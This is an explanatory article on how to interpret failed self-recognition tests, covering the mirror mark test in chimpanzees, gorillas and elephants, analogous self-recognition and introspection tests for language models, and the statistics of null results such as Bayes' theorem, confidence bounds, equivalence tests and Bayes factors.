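# Interpreting Null Results in Self-Recognition and Self-Awareness Tests for Animals and AI Systems

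## What are self-recognition and self-awareness tests, and what counts as failing one?

Self-recognition and self-awareness tests are experiments that check whether a subject has information about itself and can use it. Psychologists have given such tests to animals and young children since the early 1970s, mostly using a mirror. More recently, AI researchers have built written versions for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In these tests, a model answers questions about text it produced, its own circumstances, or what is happening inside it.

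Most animal species tested with mirrors show no sign of recognising themselves, and many AI systems do no better than chance on the written tests. A result that shows no sign of the capacity being tested is called a null result. Researchers disagree about what null results mean, because a subject can have the capacity and still fail, which is called a false negative. For example, an animal that can recognise itself may glance at the mirror and turn away, or may not mind having paint on its forehead. A model may have learned in training to decline questions about itself.

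### The mark test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test in *Chimpanzees* (1970), published in *Science*, and described it more fully in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). Several young, wild-born chimpanzees each spent 10 days alone in a small cage, facing a full-length mirror. At first they bobbed, called and made threats at the reflection as if it were an unfamiliar chimpanzee. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their own bodies that they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces.

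Gallup took this to mean that the chimpanzees recognised themselves, but he expected others to doubt it, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to check that it had no smell or feel. After the animals woke, he counted how often they touched the marked spots without the mirror, then brought it back and counted again. Touches rose more than 25-fold, and some chimpanzees looked at or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye.

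The count without a mirror is essential because apes touch their faces anyway, and they would touch an itchy mark with or without a mirror. Only an increase in touching when the mirror is present links the behavior to what the animal saw.

Gallup also anaesthetised and marked some chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. When they first saw one, they ignored the dye and behaved as if they were facing another chimpanzee. He concluded that the first group had learned to recognise themselves during their 10 days of exposure. Macaques of three species never touched the marks, even though some had up to 21 days with the mirror.

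Later experimenters often mark the animal while it is awake, so it may reach for the spot only because it felt a hand on its brow. They can control for this with a sham mark, touching the same place in the same way but leaving nothing visible. *Mirror self-recognition* (Anderson and Gallup, 2015), a review of the primate studies, describes this control in tests of Koko, a gorilla that people had raised and taught to sign. She almost never touched the target area in sham sessions, but did so almost 50 times when she had a real mark and a mirror to see it in.

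Another addition, which Gallup and two colleagues introduced in 1980, checks whether the animal is interested in marks at all. The experimenter puts a second mark on the wrist or belly, where the animal can see it directly. This is a positive control, a condition that a subject should pass if it is engaged, whether or not it has the capacity being tested. If the animal ignores this mark too, the experimenter can learn very little from its ignoring the one on its brow.

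### What researchers score as a pass

Under the usual rule, an animal passes if it touches or scrapes the hidden mark only when it can see itself in the mirror. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito also count spontaneous mirror-guided exploration of the body as a sign of self-recognition, and they give little weight to trained mark-touching. The choice of rule affects which animals fail. Anderson and Gallup credit bonobos with self-recognition based on self-exploration in studies that included no mark test. They also cite work on young chimpanzees by Bard and colleagues, in which self-recognition appeared at 24 months if any mirror-guided touch to the body counted, and at 28 months if only touches to the mark did.

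Chimpanzees and orangutans pass the mirror test, and human children begin to do so at around 18 months. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, add dolphins, elephants, magpies, Indian house crows and a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, though sceptics accept few of these. Species that have failed include macaques, baboons, capuchins, marmosets, gibbons, pigs, sea lions, African grey parrots and New Caledonian crows. Gorillas have mostly failed, with some reported exceptions. A species counts as passing if some of its members pass. Kohda and colleagues put the share at only about 30 to 40% of individuals in great apes, elephants and magpies.

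### Three kinds of test for AI systems

A language model has no body to mark, so researchers test it with questions. In one kind of test, the researcher checks whether a model can recognise its own text by showing it two passages, one of which the model wrote earlier, and asking, for example, "Which of these two summaries did you write?" Guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, so a score near 50% is a null result.

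A second kind of test measures situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. A question might read, "Is this conversation a test, or are you talking to a member of the public?" If the model has to choose from a fixed list of answers, a chance-level score again counts as a null result.

In the third kind of test, researchers ask a model to report an internal state. A model can talk fluently about its thoughts without consulting anything inside itself, so the researchers need an independent way to know the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solves this problem by inserting a known state into the model. He records the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, when the prompt concerns a particular word. He then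 subtracts the average for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents the concept. While putting this pattern back into the network, he tells the model that someone may have inserted a thought and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

To succeed, the model must say yes, name the right concept, and report the injection before the word appears in its answer, because otherwise it could infer the concept from its own output. Lindsey also runs trials with no injection as a baseline, like Gallup's count without a mirror, because a model that says yes to everything will also say yes in these trials.

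A null result in these tests can be the lack of an answer, as when a macaque leaves the dye alone, or an explicit answer, as when a model replies "no". An explicit "no" may come from a response bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the item.

### Capacity, performance and engagement

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone's more telling example is that infants drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands could explain the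 dropped toys.

Some critics object that words such as "knowledge" suit only people. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without such words. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A similar distinction applies to both animals and machines. A capacity is what a subject can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so in a given test, and performance is what it did in the test. Engagement is what a subject needs for its capacity to show in its performance: attention, motivation, a grasp of the task and readiness to respond.

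Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect a language model's good score came about without real competence, but seldom ask whether a bad score hides some. They call the assumption that failure always means a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". One of their illustrations is the mirror test, which an animal may fail because it has no motivation to remove the mark. For language models, they cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. A model often does worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when a researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to them. The explicit question adds a demand, because answering questions about grammar is a different task from tracking it.

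This reasoning could excuse any failure, because someone can always propose one more obstacle. Firestone answers that researchers can remove a suspected obstacle and test again, and that doing so sometimes confirms the failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which was much stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to talk.

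It can also be hard to say which of a test's demands are obstacles to showing a capacity and which are part of the capacity itself. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Models that did well with the normal alphabet did worse with a scrambled one. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, whereas Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting, which language models do poorly. Similarly, in a mirror test, matching one's own movements to those of the reflection could be a preliminary to self-recognition or a large part of it. A null result caused by trouble with the matching is stronger evidence against self-recognition if the matching is a large part of it.

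### The steps to a pass

Suppose that a subject does have the capacity. It must still complete four steps before the experimenter sees any sign of it.

| Step | In the mark test | In a test of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive the evidence | The animal looks for long enough, and sees well enough, to notice the mark | The text, clue or planted pattern is strong enough to affect the model's processing |
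| Understand the medium or the question | It grasps that the reflection follows its own movements | It takes "you" to refer to itself and grasps what the question asks for |
| Care about it | It finds a spot of dye worth investigating | It works on the question and does not fall back on a stock reply |
| Be able and willing to respond | It can reach the spot, and fear or aggression does not get in the way | It can answer in the format that the test demands, and its training does not push it to refuse |

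For a language model, the argument depends on whether the question triggers the processing that the test is meant to examine. "Care" is a loose word for this, and the argument doesn't require the model to have wishes.

If a subject that has the capacity and completes every step will pass, then a null result has this form:

*no capacity, or not perceived, or not understood, or not cared about, or no response*

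A capable and engaged subject can still fail by chance. If chance does not explain the failure, at least one item on the list must be true. Several may be true at once, and the null result alone does not show which.

Gallup's chimpanzees without mirror experience are a clear case. They belonged to a species that can pass and had the same dye in the same places as those that passed, but they hadn't had time to learn what a mirror does. Failure at an early step also leaves the later steps untested. We can't tell whether these chimpanzees would have cared about the dye, because an animal that sees a stranger in the mirror has no reason to touch its own brow.

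The last step can fail by itself. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject can follow what someone else wrongly believes. A base model, which is trained to continue text but not to answer questions, may be unable to reply in the test's format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong ones.

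### From a failed test to a claim about self-awareness

People who report a null result may have any of four claims in mind, each stronger than the one before:

1. It failed this test.
2. It does not recognise itself.
3. It has no self-model of this kind.
4. It has no self-awareness.

The first claim describes performance, and anyone with the video and a scoring rule can check it. The second is about capacity, and it needs evidence that the subject completed the other steps. The third goes further and concerns a self-model, which is information that a system holds about itself, such as its body, outputs, situation or internal states, and can use. An animal could have a good working model of its own body and never connect it with the image in the mirror. The fourth claim requires ruling out every other kind of self-model that might count as self-awareness, including nonvisual ones. Dogs, for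 instance, take little interest in their reflections, but Kohda and colleagues point out that they pass a smell-based test that its designers present as a version of the mirror test.

Researchers have often gone straight from the first claim to the fourth, partly because of an argument Gallup made in 1977 that a creature with no identity of its own could not recognise itself. If that is right, a creature that passes has a sense of identity. But a creature that fails may have one too, because the argument does not show that a sense of identity is enough to pass. Gallup also had evidence from monkeys, which can learn to locate food with a mirror and turn away from the glass to get it, yet do not use the mirror to inspect themselves. He thought the most likely reason was that their self-concept is missing or poorly integrated. That is a reasonable inference to the best available explanation,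 but it is only as strong as the case against the rival explanations. He also wrote that self-awareness might come in degrees, with mirror self-recognition at a high threshold, and that a less demanding test might find some self-awareness in monkeys.

The psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes kinds of self-awareness that are often conflated in this debate. As Kohda and colleagues present his scheme, public self-awareness is awareness of one's visible attributes, such as behaviour and appearance. Private self-awareness is awareness of what others cannot observe, such as one's emotions, bodily sensations and goals. At a further, meta level, an individual recognises that it has both. Gallup treats passing the mark test as evidence of private self-awareness. Morin replies that an animal could pass by matching the movements in the mirror to its own, which requires only public self-awareness.

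On Morin's reading, failure is evidence about public self-awareness at most, and an animal that ignores the dye may still be aware of its own hunger or fear. Even if Gallup is right that passing depends partly on something private, failure does not show that the private part was missing. Kohda and colleagues suggest that any animal that moves about must relate its own actions to what it senses next, and that this already counts as public self-awareness. By that standard, the fourth claim is false of every animal that has failed the mark test. Gallup and colleagues, who define self-awareness at its simplest as the ability to become the object of one's own attention, would have no reason to accept such a generous standard. Anyone who makes the fourth claim therefore has to say which definition they are using before evidence can count for or against it.

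Morin's division fits AI systems only roughly, but it helps sort their tests. Anyone can read a model's text, so recognising that text is closer to the public side, while reporting a planted concept is closer to the private side. A model could fail at either and succeed at the other. Lindsey's criteria set out what a model's answer must look like to demonstrate introspective awareness, but he notes that a model could in principle introspect without showing any trace of it in what it writes.

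## How much should a failed test lower confidence that the capacity is there?

The more likely a subject with the capacity is to pass a test, the more a failure should lower confidence that the capacity is there. If almost every capable animal passes, one that fails probably lacks the capacity, but a failure shows very little when most capable animals fail too.

People who repeat the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" tend to leave out this condition. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer traces the saying to Dugald Bell, a nineteenth-century geologist who did not always follow it. In 1897 Bell rejected the theory that the sea had covered the country while glaciers were dropping their boulders on it. He argued that a sea would have left traces in countless places, but geologists had found hardly any. The philosopher Elliott Sober later used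 Bayes' theorem to give this kind of reasoning a mathematical form.

### Bayes' theorem

Let C stand for "the subject has the capacity" and F for "the subject fails the test". P(C) is how probable the capacity seemed before the test, which statisticians call the prior. P(F | C) is the probability that a capable subject fails, and P(F | not C) is the probability that an incapable one does. The theorem gives the probability of the capacity after a failure:

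P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) / [P(F | C) × P(C) + P(F | not C) × P(not C)]

After a failed test, confidence that the subject has the capacity should equal the share of all expected failures that would come from capable subjects.

The same rule is simpler in odds. The odds on the capacity after a failure equal the odds before it multiplied by P(F | C) / P(F | not C). Sober uses this fraction, the likelihood ratio, to measure the strength of evidence. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged.

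If passing a test would raise the probability that the capacity is there, failing it must lower that probability, though perhaps by very little. This is because, as an essay on the website Read the Sequences explains, the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities one would hold after a pass and after a failure.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a capable animal has a 0.8 chance of noticing the mark, a 0.8 chance of understanding the mirror, a 0.7 chance of caring about the mark and a 0.8 chance of responding, each given that it has completed the earlier steps. Its chance of passing is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 36%. It would therefore fail nearly two times in three, even though it is likely to complete each step.

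That is close to the 30 to 40% of individuals that pass in several species credited with the capacity. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) lists the samples behind such figures: about 40% of 97 chimpanzees, 30% of 15 gorillas, 30% of three Asian elephants and 40% of five magpies. Some of these samples are tiny, and the elephant figure represents one animal. Pass rates are higher in other species. The paper lists 50% of six orangutans and all four dolphins tested, and 17 of the 18 cleaner wrasse that the team has tested passed.

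The figures are also hard to interpret. A 40% pass rate in chimpanzees could mean that all of them are capable and each has a 40% chance of passing, or that only 40% are capable and those always pass. The calculation uses the chance that a capable animal passes, which would be 40% in the first case and 100% in the second. The listed rates may be higher than is typical, because they leave out any species whose capable members pass so rarely that no experimenter has yet seen one do it.

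Still, take 0.35 as the chance that a capable animal passes, start from a prior of 0.5, and assume that an animal without the capacity never passes. After one failure:

P(C | F) = (0.65 × 0.5) / (0.65 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.39

One failure lowers the probability only a little, from 0.5 to 0.39. If ten animals of the same species fail and the failures are independent, the chance that ten capable animals would all fail is 0.65¹⁰, or about 0.0135. The probability that members of the species have the capacity then falls to 0.013.

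The drop in confidence depends on both the prior and how often capable animals pass. Someone who began at 0.9, perhaps because a closely related species passes, would be at 0.85 after one failure and 0.11 after ten. If capable animals passed only 10% of the time, ten failures would lower a prior of 0.5 to 0.26.

### Independent and shared obstacles

The figure of 0.013 holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that one capable animal's failure does not make the next one's more likely. That is a reasonable assumption if one animal was sleepy and another looked away. But if the whole species sees too poorly to make out the mark, all ten animals will fail for the same reason, and the nine failures after the first will add almost no evidence that the capacity is absent.

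Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test does not suit the species, so that even capable members always fail it. The chance of ten failures from capable animals is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0135, or about 0.507, and the probability that the capacity is there falls only to 0.34.

| Failures in a row | Probability of the capacity, independent failures | Probability of the capacity, with a 50% chance that the test does not suit the species |
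|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.000002 | 0.33 |

As more animals fail, the last column levels off at one third. By then, three possibilities are about equally likely: the species is capable but the test does not suit it, the species is incapable and the test does not suit it, or the species is incapable and the test suits it. All three lead to failure every time, so testing more animals in the same way cannot distinguish between them.

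A 50% chance that the test is unsuitable is pessimistic, but a smaller chance also matters. If the chance is 10%, the probability that the capacity is there is still 0.10 after ten failures, more than seven times what it would be if the failures were independent.

*Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, a study of zebra finches and house crows, cites work by Broesch and colleagues in which only two of 82 children in Kenya passed. The study suggests that the other 80 failed because of culture or a lack of early exposure to mirrors. Either could have affected most of the children at once, so their failures may be much weaker evidence that the capacity is missing than 80 independent failures would be.

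Animals kept at the same site may also share obstacles to passing. Altschul, Beran and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research*, point out that captive primates often take part in many experiments over their lives, which may affect how they perform. Great apes at one centre in Leipzig appear in about 250 papers published between 2006 and 2016. Ten failures at a single site may therefore be weaker evidence that the capacity is absent than ten failures spread over several sites.

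With language models, a large number of questions can make a failed test look more conclusive than it is. Suppose a model able to recognise its own text would answer 70% of two-choice questions correctly, and the model being tested gets 50 out of 100. A model that is guessing is about 6,000 times more likely to get that score, so a prior of 0.5 that the capacity is there drops to about 0.0002. But if there is a 50% chance that the wording makes even a capable model fall back on a stock answer and score at chance, the probability again falls only to one third. Another 10,000 questions in the same wording would not lower it further. Differently worded questions might, because they may not have the same obstacle. A hundred runs of one model also don't count as a hundred subjects, since every run uses the same network.

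### What zero passes rule out

An experimenter who doesn't want to choose a prior can instead work out which pass rates the failures make implausible. If the true pass rate is r, the chance that n independent subjects all fail is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the data, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against inferring from such a trial that the drug is harmless. For a mark test that no animal passes, the bounds are:

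| Animals tested | Highest pass rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

*Collaborative open science as a way to reproducibility and new insights* reviews 574 studies of primate cognition published between 2014 and 2019 and reports a median sample size of seven individuals. If all seven animals in such a sample fail a mark test, the experimenter cannot rule out the 30% pass rate that Kohda and colleagues list for gorillas.

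For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, approximates the bound as 3 divided by n. It tells reviewers to ask both how many patients a trial included and how thoroughly it looked for side effects. If nobody checks the patients' hearing, a thousand patients with no recorded hearing loss are very weak evidence that the treatment doesn't damage hearing. Similarly, the bound in a mark test applies only to the pass rate under that test's conditions, and a low pass rate may come from an obstacle that all the animals share.

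### Why a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect

In many mark tests, the experimenter runs a significance test on the difference between touches with and without the mirror. This significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the mirror makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

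A high p-value means that the data would be unsurprising if the mirror made no difference, but they might be just as unsurprising if it made a moderate difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot measure how likely that hypothesis is. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, write that a non-significant result can arise either because there is no meaningful difference or because the study had too few subjects, or too much variation between them, to detect one.

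How seriously to take the second possibility depends on the study's power, its chance of getting a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. A study with 90% power misses such an effect one time in ten, so a non-significant result is informative. With 20% power it misses the effect four times in five, so the same result is much less informative. The same rule applies to a single failed test.

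### Confidence intervals and equivalence tests

A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value because it shows the range of effect sizes that are compatible with the data. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* that if researchers ran the same experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A narrow interval around zero suggests that any effect is small, but a wide interval that includes zero is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

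An equivalence test gives researchers a way to decide whether an effect is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out effects at least that large in the positive and negative directions. If both tests succeed, any real effect is probably too small to matter. Tomek and colleagues explain that, with the usual 5% threshold for each test, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the chosen limits.

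Suppose a language model takes a two-choice test of self-recognition, and the researchers decide to treat accuracy between 45% and 55% as close to chance. The model gets half the answers right. With 100 questions, the 90% interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 questions, it runs from about 47% to 53%, and the researchers can conclude that the model's accuracy on this test is close to chance.

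Choosing the limits can be contentious. A model that scored 51% on 100,000 questions would fall well inside these limits, but guessing would be very unlikely to produce a score that high. The result would be practically useless to a company that wants a tool for detecting its own model's text, but it might be a discovery for a researcher asking whether the model has any usable information about its own writing. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what smallest difference would still support the theory, and they want researchers to state and justify their answer.

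### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor can show how many times more likely the data are if there is no effect than if there is one. Unlike a p-value, it can therefore support the absence of an effect. Halsey cites a common guideline that treats a factor of 3 as moderate evidence and 10 as strong. Values close to 1 are inconclusive.

Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. In the worked example, one failure has a Bayes factor of 1/0.65, or about 1.5, in favour of "no capacity". Ten independent failures have a factor of 74, far above the threshold for strong evidence. But if there is a 50% chance that the test does not suit the species, the factor for ten failures is just under 2, and more failures cannot raise it above 2. The factor can reach 10 only if the chance of an unsuitable test is below 10%.

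The result also depends on the effect size being compared with "no effect". In one of Halsey's invented examples, about stress hormones in zebra finches, the observed difference is small. The data favour "no difference" over a moderate difference by a ratio of only 1.35, but over a much larger difference by a ratio of 11. Each alternative in this example is a single value, whereas a Bayes factor usually averages over a range of possible effect sizes, which the researcher has to choose. In mark tests, the result similarly depends on how often capable animals are assumed to pass. Ten failures are strong evidence against the capacity if capable animals pass a third of the time, but if they pass a tenth of the time, the Bayes factor against it is only about 2.9.

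### How researchers word these results

*Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) examined 283 articles on animal cognition, behaviour and welfare to see how often researchers who had found no significant difference wrote as if there was no difference.

| Part of the article | Statements examined | Worded as "no effect" |
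|---|---|---|
| Title | 44 | 84% |
| Abstract, reporting the result | 278 | 63% |
| Results section | 276 | 41% |

The wording often became stronger between the results section and the abstract. Of 119 findings that were correctly called non-significant in the results section, 67 appeared in the abstract as "no effect". One of the correctly worded results, from a mark test on carrion crows, was that mark-directed behaviour did not increase significantly. Researchers were more careful when they drew broader conclusions. Of 63 such statements in abstracts, 71% had a qualifier such as "suggest" or were otherwise ambiguous.

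Farrar and colleagues used a strict standard, counting "we found no evidence of an effect" as a "no effect" statement, although many readers would think it harmless. They also accept that some researchers use "no difference" as shorthand for "no significant difference", which is imprecise language rather than a mistaken inference. More worryingly, the non-significant p-values were spread as one would expect if many of the studies had low power and were missing real effects. Fewer than 5% of the articles discussed the size of the effect.

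Psychologists who study people do no better. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles and estimate that 76 to 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as showing no effect. They also counted softer wording, such as saying two groups were "similar", so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Farrar and colleagues. Only 4 to 8% of articles explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

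### What follows short of proof

In *Self-recognition in primates*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (1996) wrote that experiments "cannot show definitively that animals lack any given capacity", because a defender can always blame the choice of animals or conditions. She added that such replies are not necessarily persuasive, and that experiments are meant to make a hypothesis more or less plausible. Heyes doubted that the mark test was a valid measure of self-recognition even in chimpanzees, so she was not making this point to protect the animals that fail.

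Heyes imagines a careful study in which a chimpanzee grooms itself just as often, and in the same way, with a mirror as without one. She concludes that this study would give no reason to believe that the chimpanzee can use a mirror. Bayes' theorem supports the slightly stronger conclusion that the result would be evidence against the ability, if more grooming at the mirror would have been evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a capable chimpanzee would groom more at the mirror.

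The theorem also limits how much a failure can be explained away. A defender of the capacity may propose that a shared obstacle caused the failures, but has to give that obstacle the probability it deserved before the animals failed. If nobody had reason to expect the obstacle, its probability is low, and proposing it does little to preserve confidence that the animals have the capacity.

According to Brewer, treating missing evidence as evidence of absence is useful even when nobody had much hope of finding it, because it gives researchers a reason to examine the background assumptions that link the hypothesis to the evidence. In a mark test, these include the assumptions that the animal can see the mark and is interested in removing it. Checking them can change confidence more than repeating the test. In the worked example, after ten failures, evidence that cut the chance of an unsuitable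 test from 50% to 5% would lower the probability of the capacity from 0.34 to 0.06.

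## Could the animal see the mark, understand the mirror and respond?

Researchers have explained some failures by saying that the animal avoided the mirror, did not understand it, or could not reach the mark. They can test each explanation by removing the obstacle and repeating the test.

### Gorillas and eye contact

The most common explanation for gorillas' failures is that they avoid eye contact. Kohda and colleagues call the gorilla studies a prime example of a false negative. They say that ordinary gorillas do not look each other in the face, so they do not look straight at their reflections either. Koko, who was raised by humans, did not avoid eye contact and passed the test.

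However, Koko differed from other gorillas in her upbringing as well as her gaze. In *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, a review of 21 studies, Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022) mention a proposal that gorillas lost the capacity for self-recognition during their evolution and that a rich human upbringing can restore it. They also consider the evidence on Koko tenuous, because the researchers who worked with her refused to let Gallup examine their videotapes.

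If eye contact is the obstacle, gorillas should do better with a mirror that prevents it. In 1999, Shillito, Gallup and Beck tested two gorillas, Mopie and Mandara, with mirrors set at an angle to prevent eye contact. According to Murray and colleagues, the gorillas had at least 15 hours with these mirrors but showed little interest in them. Neither touched the mark on its brow, though both showed interest in marks on their wrists. The result doesn't support the eye-contact explanation, but it is a weak test because there were only two gorillas and they hardly looked at the mirrors.

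Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*. They gave 11 gorillas and 15 chimpanzees at a Dutch zoo hand mirrors for two weeks, and clear plastic pieces of the same shape for a week before and a week after. The gorillas handled these objects for about 12 hours in total and the chimpanzees for less than an hour and a half, but both species held them up to their eyes for about the same amount of time. The cameras could not show exactly where an ape was looking, but an animal that disliked meeting a gaze would have little reason to hold a mirror in front of its own eyes.

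Two of the chimpanzees touched or groomed themselves while looking in the mirror, a total of 26 times. One gorilla did so once, too briefly for the researchers to count it as self-recognition. These results are good evidence against the eye-contact explanation but weak evidence that gorillas differ from chimpanzees. If gorillas passed at the same rate as these chimpanzees, 2 in 15, there would be a 21% chance that none of the 11 gorillas would pass.

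Murray and colleagues also asked whether poor methods in general could explain the failures. They scored each study on up to 15 points, such as whether it controlled for the smell and feel of the mark. Methods improved over the years, but studies with better methods did not find more self-recognition. Of the 15 studies that included a mark test, eight reported that a gorilla had responded to the mark, and five of those tested only one animal. One limitation of the review is that it counts Shillito's four experiments on the same two gorillas as four studies.

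Mopie eventually used a mirror to remove a sticker from himself, after trainers had taught him to remove dots from his enclosure and his body. His trainers said that the training had motivated him to show what he could do. Murray and colleagues reply that a trained response is not equivalent to a spontaneous one.

### Small mirrors for chimpanzees

In *Small Mirrors Do the Trick*, Kopp, Ebel and colleagues (2021) suspected that the usual large, fixed mirror partly explained the low pass rate in chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can mistake a full-length reflection for a rival, and it has to stay near a fixed mirror to use it. A hand mirror shows only part of the body, and the animal can take it somewhere quiet and tilt it to see inside its mouth.

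Researchers tested 47 chimpanzees from seven groups in six German zoos, keeping the animals in their groups. On each of two days, the chimpanzees had an hour with a large mirror, at least 100 by 80 cm, fixed behind a window. On two later days, they had an hour with hand mirrors measuring 12 by 8 cm, one for each animal. The researchers did not run a mark test and instead took mirror-guided exploration of the body as the sign of self-recognition.

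| Measure | Large mirror | Hand mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent on mirror-related behaviour, out of two hours | 0.7 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Chimpanzees that explored their own bodies | 11 | 17 |
| Mean number of self-explorations per chimpanzee | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Chimpanzees that threatened or attacked the mirror | 9 | 0 |

Competition for the large mirror does not explain the difference, because on average nobody was in front of it for 73% of the time.

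Of the 20 chimpanzees that explored themselves, eight did so with both kinds of mirror, nine only with a hand mirror and three only with the large one. Testing with only the large mirror would therefore have recorded nine failures by animals that later showed the behaviour. The increase in how often the chimpanzees explored themselves was statistically significant, but the increase in how many did so is less certain. If the type of mirror made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time.

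The chimpanzees also always got the large mirror first, so they had already had two hours to learn what a mirror does before they got the hand mirrors. Kopp and colleagues think the order had little effect, because interest fell between the first and second session with each type of mirror. But an animal can lose interest in a mirror and still have learned from it, and Gallup's chimpanzees needed two or three days with a mirror before they began using it to inspect themselves.

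The study also did not include a hand-held object that was not a mirror. When Vanhooland and colleagues added one, neither species handled the mirrors for longer than the plain plastic, which suggests that some of the extra activity in the German zoos was interest in a portable object. Self-exploration is harder to explain this way, because the animals watched the mirror as they did it. Small mirrors also do not guarantee success. Only 13% of the Dutch chimpanzees showed clear self-recognition, fewer than the researchers had expected even allowing for the animals' age.

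### Elephants and the size of the mirror

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli reported in 1989 that two Asian elephants had failed to recognise themselves in a mirror. In 2006, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss reported a success in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*. They tested three females at the Bronx Zoo, Happy, Maxine and Patty. *Study: Elephants Can Recognize Own Reflections*, in The New York Sun, described the mirror as 8 feet (2.4 metres) square. All three elephants examined themselves, including the insides of their mouths, but only Happy touched the mark on her head.

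Researchers long assumed that an animal must see its whole body in a mirror to connect the reflection with itself. Vanhooland and colleagues cite the Bronx Zoo paper for this assumption. If it is right, elephants could have failed the earlier test because the mirror was too small for them. The chimpanzee results count against it as a general rule, since chimpanzees explored themselves more with hand mirrors that showed only part of the body than with a large mirror.

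The two elephant studies cannot show whether mirror size affects the result, because they tested different animals and very few of them. If one capable elephant in three touches the mark, as at the Bronx Zoo, two capable elephants will both fail 44% of the time, whatever the size of the mirror. To find out, researchers would need to test the same elephants with both large and small mirrors.

The scoring rule affects the contrast more. If self-exploration counts, all three Bronx elephants passed. Gallup, who was not involved, called the evidence "compelling" in the Los Angeles Times article *But do they all think they're fat?* But Kohda and colleagues report that by 2020 he and Anderson considered the evidence conclusive only for chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans.

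Lei (2023), in *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, notes that Povinelli's elephants used their mirror to find food. So they did not simply ignore it, though they might still have had a poor view of their own heads.

### Checking whether the animal understands the mirror

Finding food with a mirror is one of several tasks that researchers use to check whether an animal can get information from a reflection. Baciadonna, Cornero and colleagues (2023), in *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, describe four, which make increasing demands:

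- Mirror-triggered search: the animal sees hidden food in the mirror and starts looking for it.
- Object discrimination: it uses the mirror to approach things it likes and avoid things it dislikes.
- Spatial locating: it uses the mirror to work out which of several places holds the food.
- Mirror-guided reaching: it can get the food only by watching its own movements in the mirror and adjusting them.

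An animal that passes one of these tasks but ignores a mark on its head understands at least that the mirror shows real things. If an animal fails all of them, we can infer little about self-recognition from its failure on the mark test. But failing a mirror-use task is also a null result and can have its own causes.

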